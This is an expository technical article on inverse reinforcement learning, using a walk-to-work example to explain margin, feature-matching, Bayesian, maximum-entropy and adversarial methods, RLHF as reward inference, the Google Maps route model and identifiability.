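# Inverse reinforcement learning and the learner's dependence on humans for the true reward

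## What inverse reinforcement learning is and who holds the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what a person is trying to achieve from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer gives a system a numerical reward, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. In the inverse problem, the reward has to be inferred from observed behaviour. The question goes back to *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page conference abstract by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the rewards under which a given behaviour is the best possible, and derived three algorithms for choosing among them.

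Ng and Russell had two reasons for wanting an answer. The first was scientific. Reinforcement learning might be a good model of how people and animals learn, and testing that idea on a living creature requires finding out what reward the creature is pursuing. The second was practical. Engineers who want a machine to do a job well often cannot write down what "well" means. Abbeel and Ng give driving as the example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). A driver balances many considerations at once, and few people could state the exact weights, though a competent driver can easily show them by driving.

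### A walk to work

Suppose a learner, meaning an AI system that infers a reward and acts on its estimate, watches a person walk to work each morning. It will later plan trips for them. The person can take the road, which takes 20 minutes, or a much prettier park path, which takes 30. The city sometimes closes a footbridge on the park path for repairs, and the detour makes the whole walk 40 minutes.

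The usual mathematical description of such a situation is a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The states are the situations a person can be in, here "bridge open" and "bridge shut". The actions are the road and the path. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action, such as the chance of finding the bridge open tomorrow. ("Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action.) The reward function gives a number to each state and action, with higher numbers being better for the person. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

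Suppose this person loses one point for each minute of walking and gains 15 for the scenery in the park. These numbers make up the true reward, the reward function that the human holds and the learner never observes directly.

| | Road | Park path |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge open | −20 | −30 + 15 = −15 |
| Bridge shut | −20 | −40 + 15 = −25 |

A policy is a rule saying which action to take in each state, or with what probability. The best policy for this person is to take the path when the bridge is open and the road when it is shut. The value of a policy π from a starting state s is the discounted reward it can be expected to bring in:

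$$V_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

With γ = 0.9 and a bridge that never shuts, taking the path every morning has a value of −15/(1 − 0.9) = −150, and taking the road every morning has a value of −200. The best achievable value satisfies Bellman's equation, which splits it into today's reward and the discounted value of wherever today's action leads:

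$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

In most problems, planning is hard because of the second term. Here the choice of route doesn't affect the bridge, so the second term makes no difference and it is enough to compare single mornings.

Regret is the true reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. A planner that always sends this person down the road has a regret of 5 on each morning with the bridge open, and of 50 over the long run in the case just computed. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) score a learner by the regret of the policy that is best for its inferred reward. An experimenter who has set the true reward can calculate this regret, but the learner cannot, because it does not know the true reward.

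### Three sources of instruction

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment returns a reward after each step. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives chess as a clear example, where a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and a program that plays itself often enough can surpass the best human players using that signal alone. A route planner trained this way would try the road and receive −20, try the path and receive −15, and soon prefer the path. Someone still has to specify those rewards. Google DeepMind (2021) imagines a person, Alice, who chooses a task and translates it into a signal from which a learning agent, Bob, learns. The environment returns a reward only because Alice has put it there, and it is far from clear what reward she should choose for scrambling an egg or planning a pleasant walk.

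Imitation does without a reward altogether. The system fits a rule to recorded pairs of situation and action, as it might fit a rule to labelled photographs, with no assumption that the actions were good ones. Shown a month of walks with the bridge open, it will reproduce the path. It has no data for the first morning with the bridge shut, and if it carries on as before it costs the person 5 points. (Usage varies: *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) counts inverse reinforcement learning as a branch of imitation learning. Here "imitation" means copying actions without estimating a reward.)

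Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings and asks a different question of them. The formal statement, as in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), starts from a Markov decision process with its reward function removed, together with a set of demonstrations. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them. The task is to find a reward function R under which the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ is optimal, so that for every state s and every other policy π

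$$V^{R}_{\pi_E}(s) \ge V^{R}_{\pi}(s).$$

In the walker's case, suppose the learner already knows how much reward each minute takes away and lacks only the value of the scenery, w. The walker takes the path every morning the bridge is open, so −30 + w must be at least −20, which means w is at least 10. If the learner initially allowed values from 0 to 40, the range narrows to 10 to 40. This inference depends on a human model, an assumption about how a person's reward produces their behaviour. Here, the assumption is that the walker always picks the better route. A walker who takes the path out of habit, or who has never noticed the road, would produce the same recordings even if w were below 10.

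### Why practice cannot correct a wrong estimate

Suppose the learner settles on 25, the middle of the range. When the bridge shuts, it values the path at −40 + 25 = −15 and the road at −20, so it plans the path. But the scenery is worth only 15 to this person, so the path's true value is −40 + 15 = −25. The person arrives at the office after 40 minutes, exactly as the learner predicted. The learner could repeat the experiment for a year without any measurement contradicting it, because nothing in the park measures how much this person values the scenery.

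The same point shows up in the algebra of trial and error. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action is in each state, and after every step revises it by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right],$$

where α is a step size and s′ is the state that followed. The r in the bracket is the only place where information about good and bad gets in. In ordinary reinforcement learning it arrives from outside. A learner that has inferred its reward has no such number to insert and must use its own estimate, r̂. Under the usual conditions the procedure still converges, and what it converges to is the best policy for r̂. More practice makes the learner better at pursuing whatever it has inferred, right or wrong.

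Trial and error is still useful for learning facts about the world. By walking the routes or simulating them, a learner can find out how long the detour takes or how often the city shuts the bridge, but not how much the person minds. The person's behaviour is evidence about the reward, not the reward itself. Only further evidence from or about the human can correct a wrong estimate. That evidence could be a complaint, an answer to a question, a morning when the person ignores the plan and takes the road, or a worn track across the grass that shows where people like to go.

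Jiang, Singh and a co-author formalised this dependence. Their agent acts for a human in one task after another. Each time it does worse than the human would have done, the human is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour. The aim is to keep the number of surprises small. The agent is corrected only when the human is surprised, so an error that the human overlooks goes uncorrected.

Saying that the human holds the reward is an idealisation, because people sometimes have to learn what they like. Somebody who has just moved to a city may need a few weeks to discover how much they like the park. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person who chooses repeatedly among options of unknown payoff while a robot tries to help. The robot sees which options the person picks but never sees the payoffs. The person's early choices are partly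 experiments, so a robot that treats them as settled preferences will misjudge what the person wants. The person still has more direct access to the reward than the robot does, because the person experiences it.

### What an inferred reward is good for

Rewards are hard to pin down, but inferring them can still be more useful than copying the behaviour, largely because a reward can guide the learner in situations that the demonstrations do not cover. For example, a learner that knew the scenery was worth 15 would switch to the road on the first morning the bridge was shut, even if it had never seen anyone do so.

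Economists have wanted the same thing for as long. Rawat and Rust compare inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions and independently developed much the same mathematics. Their example is Denmark's tax on new cars, which has been among the highest in the world for so long that past data contain little variation from which to forecast the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then used the estimate to compute how those owners would respond to untried taxes.

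In an experiment by Fu and colleagues, described by Rawat and Rust, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. A policy trained by imitation failed completely, but training on a reward inferred from the same sort of demonstrations produced a new, crawling gait. The method used to infer that reward was designed to remove anything specific to the original body and surroundings, though, and its guarantee holds only under narrow conditions. Transfer is a reason to want the right reward, but it doesn't ensure that the learner has found it. Two rewards that explain the same behaviour equally well in one environment can lead to different behaviour in the next, as 15 and 25 do once the bridge shuts.

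A learner with a reward can also do better than the person it watched. Suppose the walker has never noticed a cut-through in the park that saves five minutes and is just as pretty. A planner with a map and the right reward will take it, for a reward of −10 instead of −15, while a learner that only imitates the walker will not. Google Maps does something similar. Rawat and Rust report that engineers there estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24%. But the learner has to tell an oversight from a preference, since the walker may know about the cut-through and dislike it after dark.

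A final advantage of the reward function is that, according to Ng and Russell, it often describes behaviour more compactly than the policy does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes them calling the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In a real city, the policy would need an entry for every street corner in every kind of weather, while the reward might need only a few weights, for travel time, scenery, hills and traffic.

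### Inferring once, or continuing to learn

Once there is an estimate, a builder can do two quite different things with it, and the shared vocabulary makes them easy to confuse.

In the simpler design, the learner watches, estimates the reward, and then optimises that estimate without supervision. The basic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, follows this design. Developers fit a reward model, a network that scores outputs as a stand-in for human judgement, and then train the language model against it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that once the learner is working and will get no more evidence about the reward, it can do no better than to optimise the average of the rewards it still considers possible. For the walker, every value from 10 to 40 is equally likely, so the average is 25, and the learner sends the person round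 the 40-minute detour each time the bridge shuts.

In the other design, the learner's objective is always the human's true reward rather than an estimate of it, and everything the human does remains evidence about that reward. Builders in this tradition say that the learner is "paid" by the human's reward, meaning that the reward determines what counts as success, although the learner never observes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this as a game between human and robot, now usually called an assistance game. Later versions also hide the reward from the learner. In the version that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues set out to scale up in *AssistanceZero* (2025), the assistant cannot observe the goal it shares with the user. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, the assistant observes only the human's actions.

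On the first morning with the bridge shut, a learner of this second kind can leave the choice to the person and watch. The person takes the road, so the scenery must be worth no more than 20, and the range shrinks from 10–40 to 10–20. The learner can calculate the expected gain from watching in advance. If it acts on the average value of the scenery, it takes the path, with an expected result of −15. If it first finds out which side of 20 the value lies on, it takes the road one time in three, at −20, and the path two times in three, at −10 on average. The expected result is then about −13.3, so the observation is worth about 1.7 points. Russell makes the general point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a designer may average out uncertainty about the objective if nothing can ever resolve it, but that this step is invalid if more evidence might arrive.

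Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also argue that the machine should aim to increase the person's reward, not adopt that reward as its own. A robot that infers from someone's morning behaviour that they want coffee should help them get it, rather than want coffee itself. A trip planner that adopted the walker's reward would try to get itself into the park.

Russell's three principles for designing AI systems, from *Human Compatible* (2019), summarise the second design. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell contrasts these principles with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. The standard model still applies as a special case, for the rare task whose objective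 someone can state completely and correctly.

The principles describe an aim and a flow of information, but they don't establish how well either will work in a given machine. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) start from all three principles but warn that people may not be able to control a robot built to follow them. They argue that control depends on whether people can switch the robot off.

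## Inferring a reward from demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

From a month of walks through the park, the learner could conclude only that the scenery is worth between 10 and 40 points. To plan a trip, it needs either a single number or a probability for each possible value. Researchers have devised several procedures for producing these, which differ in how they choose among rewards that fit the recordings equally well and in how they interpret unexpected behavior.

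Most of them start by shrinking the problem. The designer writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are things the learner can measure, such as minutes, scenery and hills:

$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$$

Only the weights w are then unknown. According to Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, the classical procedures also take the states, actions and transition probabilities as known. The learner therefore starts with an accurate map and knows how often the bridge shuts. If the walker cares about street lighting but the designer left it off the list of features, no choice of weights gives the true reward.

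### Choosing the widest margin

Ng and Russell's method of 2000 assumes that the person always takes the best action. Call that action $a_1$ in every state, let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities under action a, and let R list one reward per state. The person's behaviour is then optimal exactly when

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

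The product $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the value of each state if the person keeps acting as usual. So the inequality means that no single departure from the usual behaviour leads, on average, to states of higher value.

These conditions are linear in R, which means that a standard linear programme can search the rewards that meet them. Many do, including a reward of zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell added a tie-breaker. Among the rewards that qualify, and within a cap on their size, they choose the one that maximises

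$$\sum_s \Big[ Q(s,a_1) - \max_{a \ne a_1} Q(s,a) \Big] - \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1.$$

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and then acting as the person usually does. The sum is the margin by which the value of the person's choices exceeds that of the next best ones, and λ sets the size of the penalty on large rewards.

For the walker on a morning with the bridge open, the margin is (−30 + w) − (−20), or w − 10, and the penalty is λw. The walks limit w to between 10 and 40, and the designer's choice of λ determines which end of that range the learner picks. If λ is below 1, the score is highest when w is 40, and the learner will send the walker round the long detour when the bridge shuts. If λ is above 1, the score is highest when w is 10, and the learner will choose the road instead.

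A single unusual choice can also mislead a learner that assumes the walker always chooses perfectly. Suppose the walker takes the road once, with the bridge open, because it is raining. A perfect chooser uses both routes only when they are equally good, so the learner must conclude that the scenery is worth exactly 10.

### Matching what the person collects

Abbeel and Ng's method of 2004 gets round the choice of weights. For any policy π, add up the discounted features that it can be expected to collect:

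$$\mu(\pi) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy is $w^\top\mu(\pi)$. A policy that collects the same feature totals as the person earns the same reward under every possible $w$, including the true one. If the totals are at most ε apart and $w$ has length at most 1, the values differ by at most ε.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the person most outperforms it. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to a list, and looks for weights under which the person outperforms every policy on the list. It repeats these steps until no weights put the person more than ε ahead of all the listed policies. At that point, some mixture of those policies matches the person closely enough.

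A learner that uses this method can perform as well as the person without knowing what the person wants, but this is guaranteed only in the environment where the demonstrations took place. The walker spends 30 minutes and gets one helping of scenery each morning, and the learner can match that exactly while the bridge is open. Once the bridge closes, the road takes 20 minutes and has no scenery, while the path takes 40 minutes and has one helping. No mixture of the two matches the old totals, so the learner needs the weights to choose between them.

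An early success brought inverse reinforcement learning wide attention. Arora and Doshi recount that researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the inferred reward to train a real remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

### Softmax choice

Most later work drops the perfect chooser in favour of softmax choice, the assumption that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For a person with reward r who picks c from a set of options C, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as

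$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the better option. If one route is worth 1 and the other 0, a person with β = 1 takes the better one about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 takes it 99.3% of the time.

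Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential softmax formula by assuming that a person settles for good enough, meaning that their average reward is within some fixed distance of the best. Softmax is the most random way of choosing that meets this condition, so using it adds the fewest further assumptions about the person.

Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption about how people choose. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, the person always picks the best option, but the observer can't see part of each option's value. For example, the learner doesn't know about the rain or the errand at the chemist's that the walker is taking into account. If these hidden parts follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the person's choices follow exactly the softmax probabilities from the observer's point of view.

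How a machine should help depends on which picture is correct. A good assistant would have steered the walker back to the park if taking the road that morning was a mistake, but would have kept out of the way if the walker had a reason. Since the formula is the same in both cases, the learner cannot tell from any number of recorded routes which kind of person it is watching.

### Weighing the candidates with Bayes' rule

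In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir combined softmax choice with Bayes' rule. Instead of settling on one reward, their learner keeps a probability for every candidate and revises it after each observed action:

$$P(R \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto P(R) \prod_i \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*_R(s_i,a_i))}{\sum_{a}\exp(\beta\, Q^*_R(s_i,a))}$$

$Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the long-run value, under R, of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. It replaces the immediate reward because a sensible person also considers an action's later consequences.

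Suppose that, in a simplified version of the walk, the learner considers only two candidate rewards, "wants scenery" and "wants speed", and starts with even odds. The preferred route has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and β is 1. Someone who wants scenery walks through the park with probability e/(e + 1), and someone who wants speed does so with probability 1/(e + 1). Each walk through the park therefore multiplies the odds in favour of scenery by e, about 2.72.

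| Park walks | Odds for "wants scenery" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20.1 to 1 | 95.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% |

The learner's near-certainty after ten walks depends heavily on the model of the human. At β = 0.1, each walk multiplies the odds by only 1.105, and ten walks leave the learner with a probability of 73.1%. The calculation also treats each morning as a separate decision. If the walker decided once and then followed habit, ten walks provide about as much evidence as one.

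The 99.995% also only compares the two candidates. A walker who takes the park to avoid a dog on the road would produce the same figure. A mixed record would also be less informative than it appears. Each morning on the road divides the odds by e, so ten park walks and seven road walks give the same 95.3% as three park walks, although neither candidate predicts such an even split.

Keeping a full set of probabilities over possible rewards takes a lot of computation, because the learner must solve a planning problem for each reward it considers. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field's most popular method, Gleave and Toyer (2022) noted that researchers had shown the full Bayesian approach working only in fairly simple environments. Larger systems usually keep the softmax assumption and look for the single most likely reward. This takes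 much less computation, but it leaves no record of how unsure the learner should be.

### Maximum causal entropy

The method that Gleave and Toyer review comes from Brian Ziebart, who set it out in full in 2010. It begins, like Abbeel and Ng's, with a policy that must match the person's feature totals. Usually many policies do, and Ziebart's rule is to take the most random of them, on the grounds that any extra regularity would be the learner's own invention. The measure of randomness is causal entropy:

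$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t H(A_t \mid S_t)$$

H measures how unpredictable the person's action is, given their current state. "Causal" means that the measure uses only what the person could know at the time. An earlier version from 2008 measured the randomness of whole journeys, including the part due to chance. Gleave and Toyer explain that when outcomes depend on chance, that version tends to favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky results.

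The solution to this problem is again softmax choice, with β absorbed into the weights. A learner can find the weights iteratively.

The first part of the cycle is a backward pass, which works out how a softmax chooser with the current weights would behave. It runs from the end of the journey to the start and computes

$$Q(s,a) = w^\top\phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

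This is Bellman's equation with a smooth substitute for the maximum. The chooser takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Next comes a forward pass. The learner starts from the places where the recorded journeys began, follows these probabilities through the map, and adds up the features that the simulated chooser collects on average. Finally it compares those totals with the person's and adjusts the weights:

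$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{expert}} - \mu_{\text{model}})$$

The bracket is the gradient, the direction in which the recorded behaviour becomes more probable fastest. It is easy to check for a single choice. The log-probability of choosing a is $w^\top\phi(a) - \log\sum_{a'}\exp(w^\top\phi(a'))$. Its derivative with respect to w is the features of the chosen option minus the average features that the model expected:

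$$\nabla_w \log P(a) = \phi(a) - \sum_{a'} P(a')\,\phi(a')$$

Suppose the walker goes through the park on 80% of mornings, and the only feature, with weight w, is whether the route goes through the park. With w = 0, the model predicts 50%. The gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so a step of size 1 raises w to 0.3. The model now predicts 57.4%, and the next gradient is about 0.23. The updates continue until w reaches 1.39, where the model predicts 80% and the gradient is zero.

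If the walker takes the park every morning, the weight w never converges. However large w becomes, the model still predicts some chance of taking the road, so the next step raises w again. The method infers how strong a preference is from how often the person departs from it, so someone who never does appears to have an infinitely strong preference. In practice, designers limit w by adding a penalty or a prior, which introduces some of their own judgement about how strong a preference can be.

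Mathematically, the weights are penalties that make the model's totals match the person's. Interpreting them as a reward is a further step, which Gleave and Toyer call "(somewhat) justified" because the resulting equations closely resemble Bellman's. They also note that the same cycle works if a neural network replaces the weighted sum. The feature-matching argument then no longer applies, but the learner still maximises the probability of what the person did.

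### Adversarial methods

Each iteration of Ziebart's method requires a full backward pass, which requires the transition probabilities. Neither is practical for a robot with many joints. Adversarial methods avoid both by training two networks against each other. A policy acts in the environment, and a discriminator estimates whether each sample of behaviour came from the person or from the policy. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and making the policy's behaviour harder to distinguish from the person's.

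In the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning, the aim is a policy, and the discriminator has little to offer once training succeeds. If policy and person behave identically, its best estimate is one half for everything. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, by Fu and colleagues, recovers a reward by giving the discriminator a fixed form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

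When D is one half everywhere, exp f equals π, so f is the logarithm of the person's action probabilities. Under softmax choice, this logarithm is the long-run advantage of each action. Fu and colleagues split f into two parts to separate the immediate reward from that advantage. This method produced the two-legged crawl described earlier.

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, show that the main adversarial methods differ only in how they measure the distance between the person's behaviour and the policy's. These methods are practical because the learner needs only to run its policy and observe what happens. But training can be unstable, and the learner must run the policy in the environment, or in a good simulation of it, while the policy is still bad at the task.

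### Other kinds of feedback

Demonstrations are not always available, but people also reveal what they want in other ways. Jeon and colleagues argue that most of these fit the softmax formula too, once a designer specifies the set of options the person was choosing from, whether or not anyone laid them out, and how each option translates into something that has a reward. The translation is needed because a reward function can score a route but not a thumbs-up.

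| What the walker does | Options | What the choice compares |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to work | Every possible walk | The walk taken with all the others |
| Picks one of two suggested routes | The two routes | One route with the other |
| Pulls the guide off its planned route | Every possible pull at that moment | The plan, bent to fit this pull, with the plan bent other ways |
| Approves or disapproves of a trip | Approve, disapprove | The trip with the one the walker expected |
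| Switches the guide off | Off, or let it continue | Stopping there with finishing the trip |

All of this evidence can go into one calculation. In the example with two candidates, a walk multiplies the odds for scenery by e. So does a comparison in which the walker picks the park over the road, and so does the walker's approval of a park trip when they expected the road. One walk, one comparison and one approval give scenery a probability of 95.3%, the same as three walks.

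Switching the guide off is weaker evidence. Suppose the guide sets off down the road, the walker switches it off, and stopping is worth 0 to either kind of person. Someone who wants scenery would do this half the time, since the road is also worth 0 to them, and someone who wants speed would do it 27% of the time. The odds that the walker wants scenery therefore rise by a factor of only 1.86. The learner finds out that the walker objected to the road, but gets no direct evidence of what they would have liked instead.

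A demonstration usually narrows the candidate rewards more than a comparison does, because the person has chosen it over more alternatives. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a room with a rug. When a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the robot can learn about the rug but not about the goal. When the person demonstrates a path, the rejected alternatives include paths that never reach the goal, so the robot also learns that the goal matters.

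But those alternatives exist only in the learner's model. A walker who has never noticed the road is choosing only among paths in the park, yet the learner includes the road among the options and still multiplies the odds by e. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for every kind of feedback whose options are implicit. Explicit comparisons avoid it, which is one reason to ask questions even when recordings are plentiful.

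### Language models

Comparisons are also the usual raw material of RLHF. Take the softmax formula with just two options, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and β = 1. Dividing the top and bottom by $\exp r(y_1)$ gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\exp r(y_1)}{\exp r(y_1) + \exp r(y_2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))\big)} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, and σ is the logistic function. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, the model predicts that a person will prefer it 73.1% of the time. With a 3-point lead, that rises to 95.3%.

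Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt x, in which a person preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, and fit the reward model by maximising

$$\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^-)\big).$$

When the reward is linear in features, the gradient is the features of the chosen answer minus the average features under the model, as in Ziebart's method.

Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a Markov decision process whose reward is missing. The state is the text so far, an action chooses the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition appends it. Nothing in this process indicates whether the finished answer is helpful, so developers must infer a reward from people. On this view, RLHF is inverse reinforcement learning with comparisons in place of demonstrations. Comparisons take less effort to collect, because most people find it easier to pick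 the better of two answers than to write a good one.

Sun and van der Schaar also count direct preference optimisation as inverse reinforcement learning. This popular alternative trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the softmax relation in reverse, to infer reward from probability. If the best policy gives an answer a probability that rises exponentially with its reward, differences in log-probability can stand in for differences in reward.

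Supervised fine-tuning looks like a harder case. Here developers train the model to reproduce example answers token by token, which is imitation in the plainest sense. Yet Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that the training objective is a special case of an inverse reinforcement learning method, inverse soft Q-learning. The proof assumes no discounting and no extra penalty on the reward. Its core is a short piece of algebra. Under softmax choice, the log-probability of a token is Q(s, a) − V(s), and without discounting Q(s, a) is r(s, a) + V(s′), where s′ is the text with the token added. Therefore

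$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The V terms all cancel when summed over a whole answer, except the first and last. The model's log-probabilities are therefore a reward for each token, up to an adjustment that doesn't change the best policy.

Li and colleagues then used this reward to train a fine-tuned model further. Log-probabilities are never positive, so maximising their sum would favour short answers. To avoid this, the researchers subtracted the log-probabilities of a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning and used the difference as the reward. Across four base models and four instruction-following tests, this further training consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning. In one worked arithmetic example, the reward was low at the digit where the researchers had inserted an error.

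This is good evidence that fine-tuned models contain a usable training signal, but much weaker evidence that the signal is what a person wants. Rawat and Rust point out that using the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities as a reward reproduces any behaviour perfectly, but that this reward generally differs from the true one. The equivalence would also hold for a model fine-tuned on bad answers. The example answers in this experiment came partly from other language models, so the reward was inferred partly from machine demonstrations rather than human ones.

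RLHF learns from human choices, but the analogy with the walker is loose there too. The walker lives with the consequences of a route, whereas an annotator who picks the worse of two answers usually loses nothing. The formula also uses a single reward function $r_\theta(x,y)$ that doesn't depend on who is judging. If half of the annotators like brief answers and half like long ones, the reward model has to fit their choices as if one person with no consistent preference had made them all.

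The scores also may not measure how much people prefer one answer to another. According to Sun and van der Schaar, developers adopted the Bradley-Terry model largely because it worked. For tasks like picking the best of several answers, only the order of the scores matters. A plain classifier trained to label answers as preferred or not also gets the order right, and often does better than Bradley-Terry when the annotations are noisy.

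### Google Maps

The route-planning system mentioned earlier is the closest full-scale counterpart to the walk-to-work example. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system was built.

Each of the roughly 200 million states is a stretch of road, and each action is a turn. The demonstrations are trips people made over two weeks with navigation running, with their names removed. Of these, 110 million were used for training and 10 million for validation. The features include predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, road surface and road type.

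The reward's compact form was practical here because one number for each turn works for every destination. Barnes and colleagues could compute those numbers once, store them, and use an ordinary route-finding algorithm for each request.

To make training feasible, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions with a separate reward model for each, and merged stretches of road where a driver has no choice to make. The merging, together with a tidier layout of junctions, made training 2.7 times faster. They also changed the human model so that the driver chooses the next few turns noisily, by softmax, and then follows the single best route to the destination. With zero noisy turns, the method reduces to a maximum-margin one; with one, to a form of Ramachandran and Amir's method; and with an unlimited number, to Ziebart's. Ten turns gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster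 than Ziebart's method. Barnes and colleagues suspect that people plan this way too, working out the next stretch carefully and the rest roughly.

The headline gain of 16 to 24% is a relative improvement in how often the suggested route exactly matches the one the person took. The baseline is the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% of trips to 49.6%. The overlap between the two routes, a more lenient measure, rose from 69% to 72%. The 24% figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which the team had no worldwide data.

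Results from nine test cities show where the improvement came from.

| Method (driving, nine cities) | Exact matches, simple reward | Exact matches, richest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | – |
| Maximum margin, no noise | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian, single best estimate | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Ten noisy turns, then best route | 45.5% | 50.3% |

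When the reward was a simple weighted sum of features, the method that assumes people choose perfectly did no better than the hand-tuned penalties. Methods that allow for noise in those choices did about three percentage points better, with little difference among them. The richer reward added roughly another five points to each. It combines a neural network with a separate adjustable number for every turn from one stretch of road to the next, and these numbers make up nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters.

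Those separate numbers can capture facts that no list of features would include, but not all of them reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a convenient street as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used the street anyway. The learner could not revise the map, so it compensated by giving that street a large positive reward. The routes improved, but a test that counts matching routes cannot show whether the learner has a better account of what drivers want or has only made up for an error in the map.

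Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, but they accept that their system will still learn some rewards that do not reflect users' real preferences. The drivers also had navigation running, so some were presumably following a route that Google Maps had suggested. For those trips, agreement between the model and the driver partly reflects Google Maps' own suggestion.

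## Checking how far rational behaviour determines the reward

All the methods so far have to choose among rewards that fit the recordings equally well, and it is natural to hope that more recordings would settle the choice. So suppose that the learner's human model is exactly right and that it can watch the person for as long as it likes. Identifiability is the question of whether even this much evidence would single out one reward function. Usually it would not, and human error has nothing to do with it. (Error adds an ambiguity of its own, which the next section takes up.)

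Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that someone who follows softmax choice and keeps returning to every state will eventually try every action there. The learner can count how often they take each action and where it leads, and in the limit these counts give the exact policy and transition probabilities. The learner must still work out which rewards are consistent with them.

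### Zeros, constants and scale

A reward of zero everywhere fits anything a perfectly rational person does, because it makes every policy optimal. A reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else fits just as well. Neither is a plausible account of what anyone wants, but no recording of the person's behaviour can rule either out.

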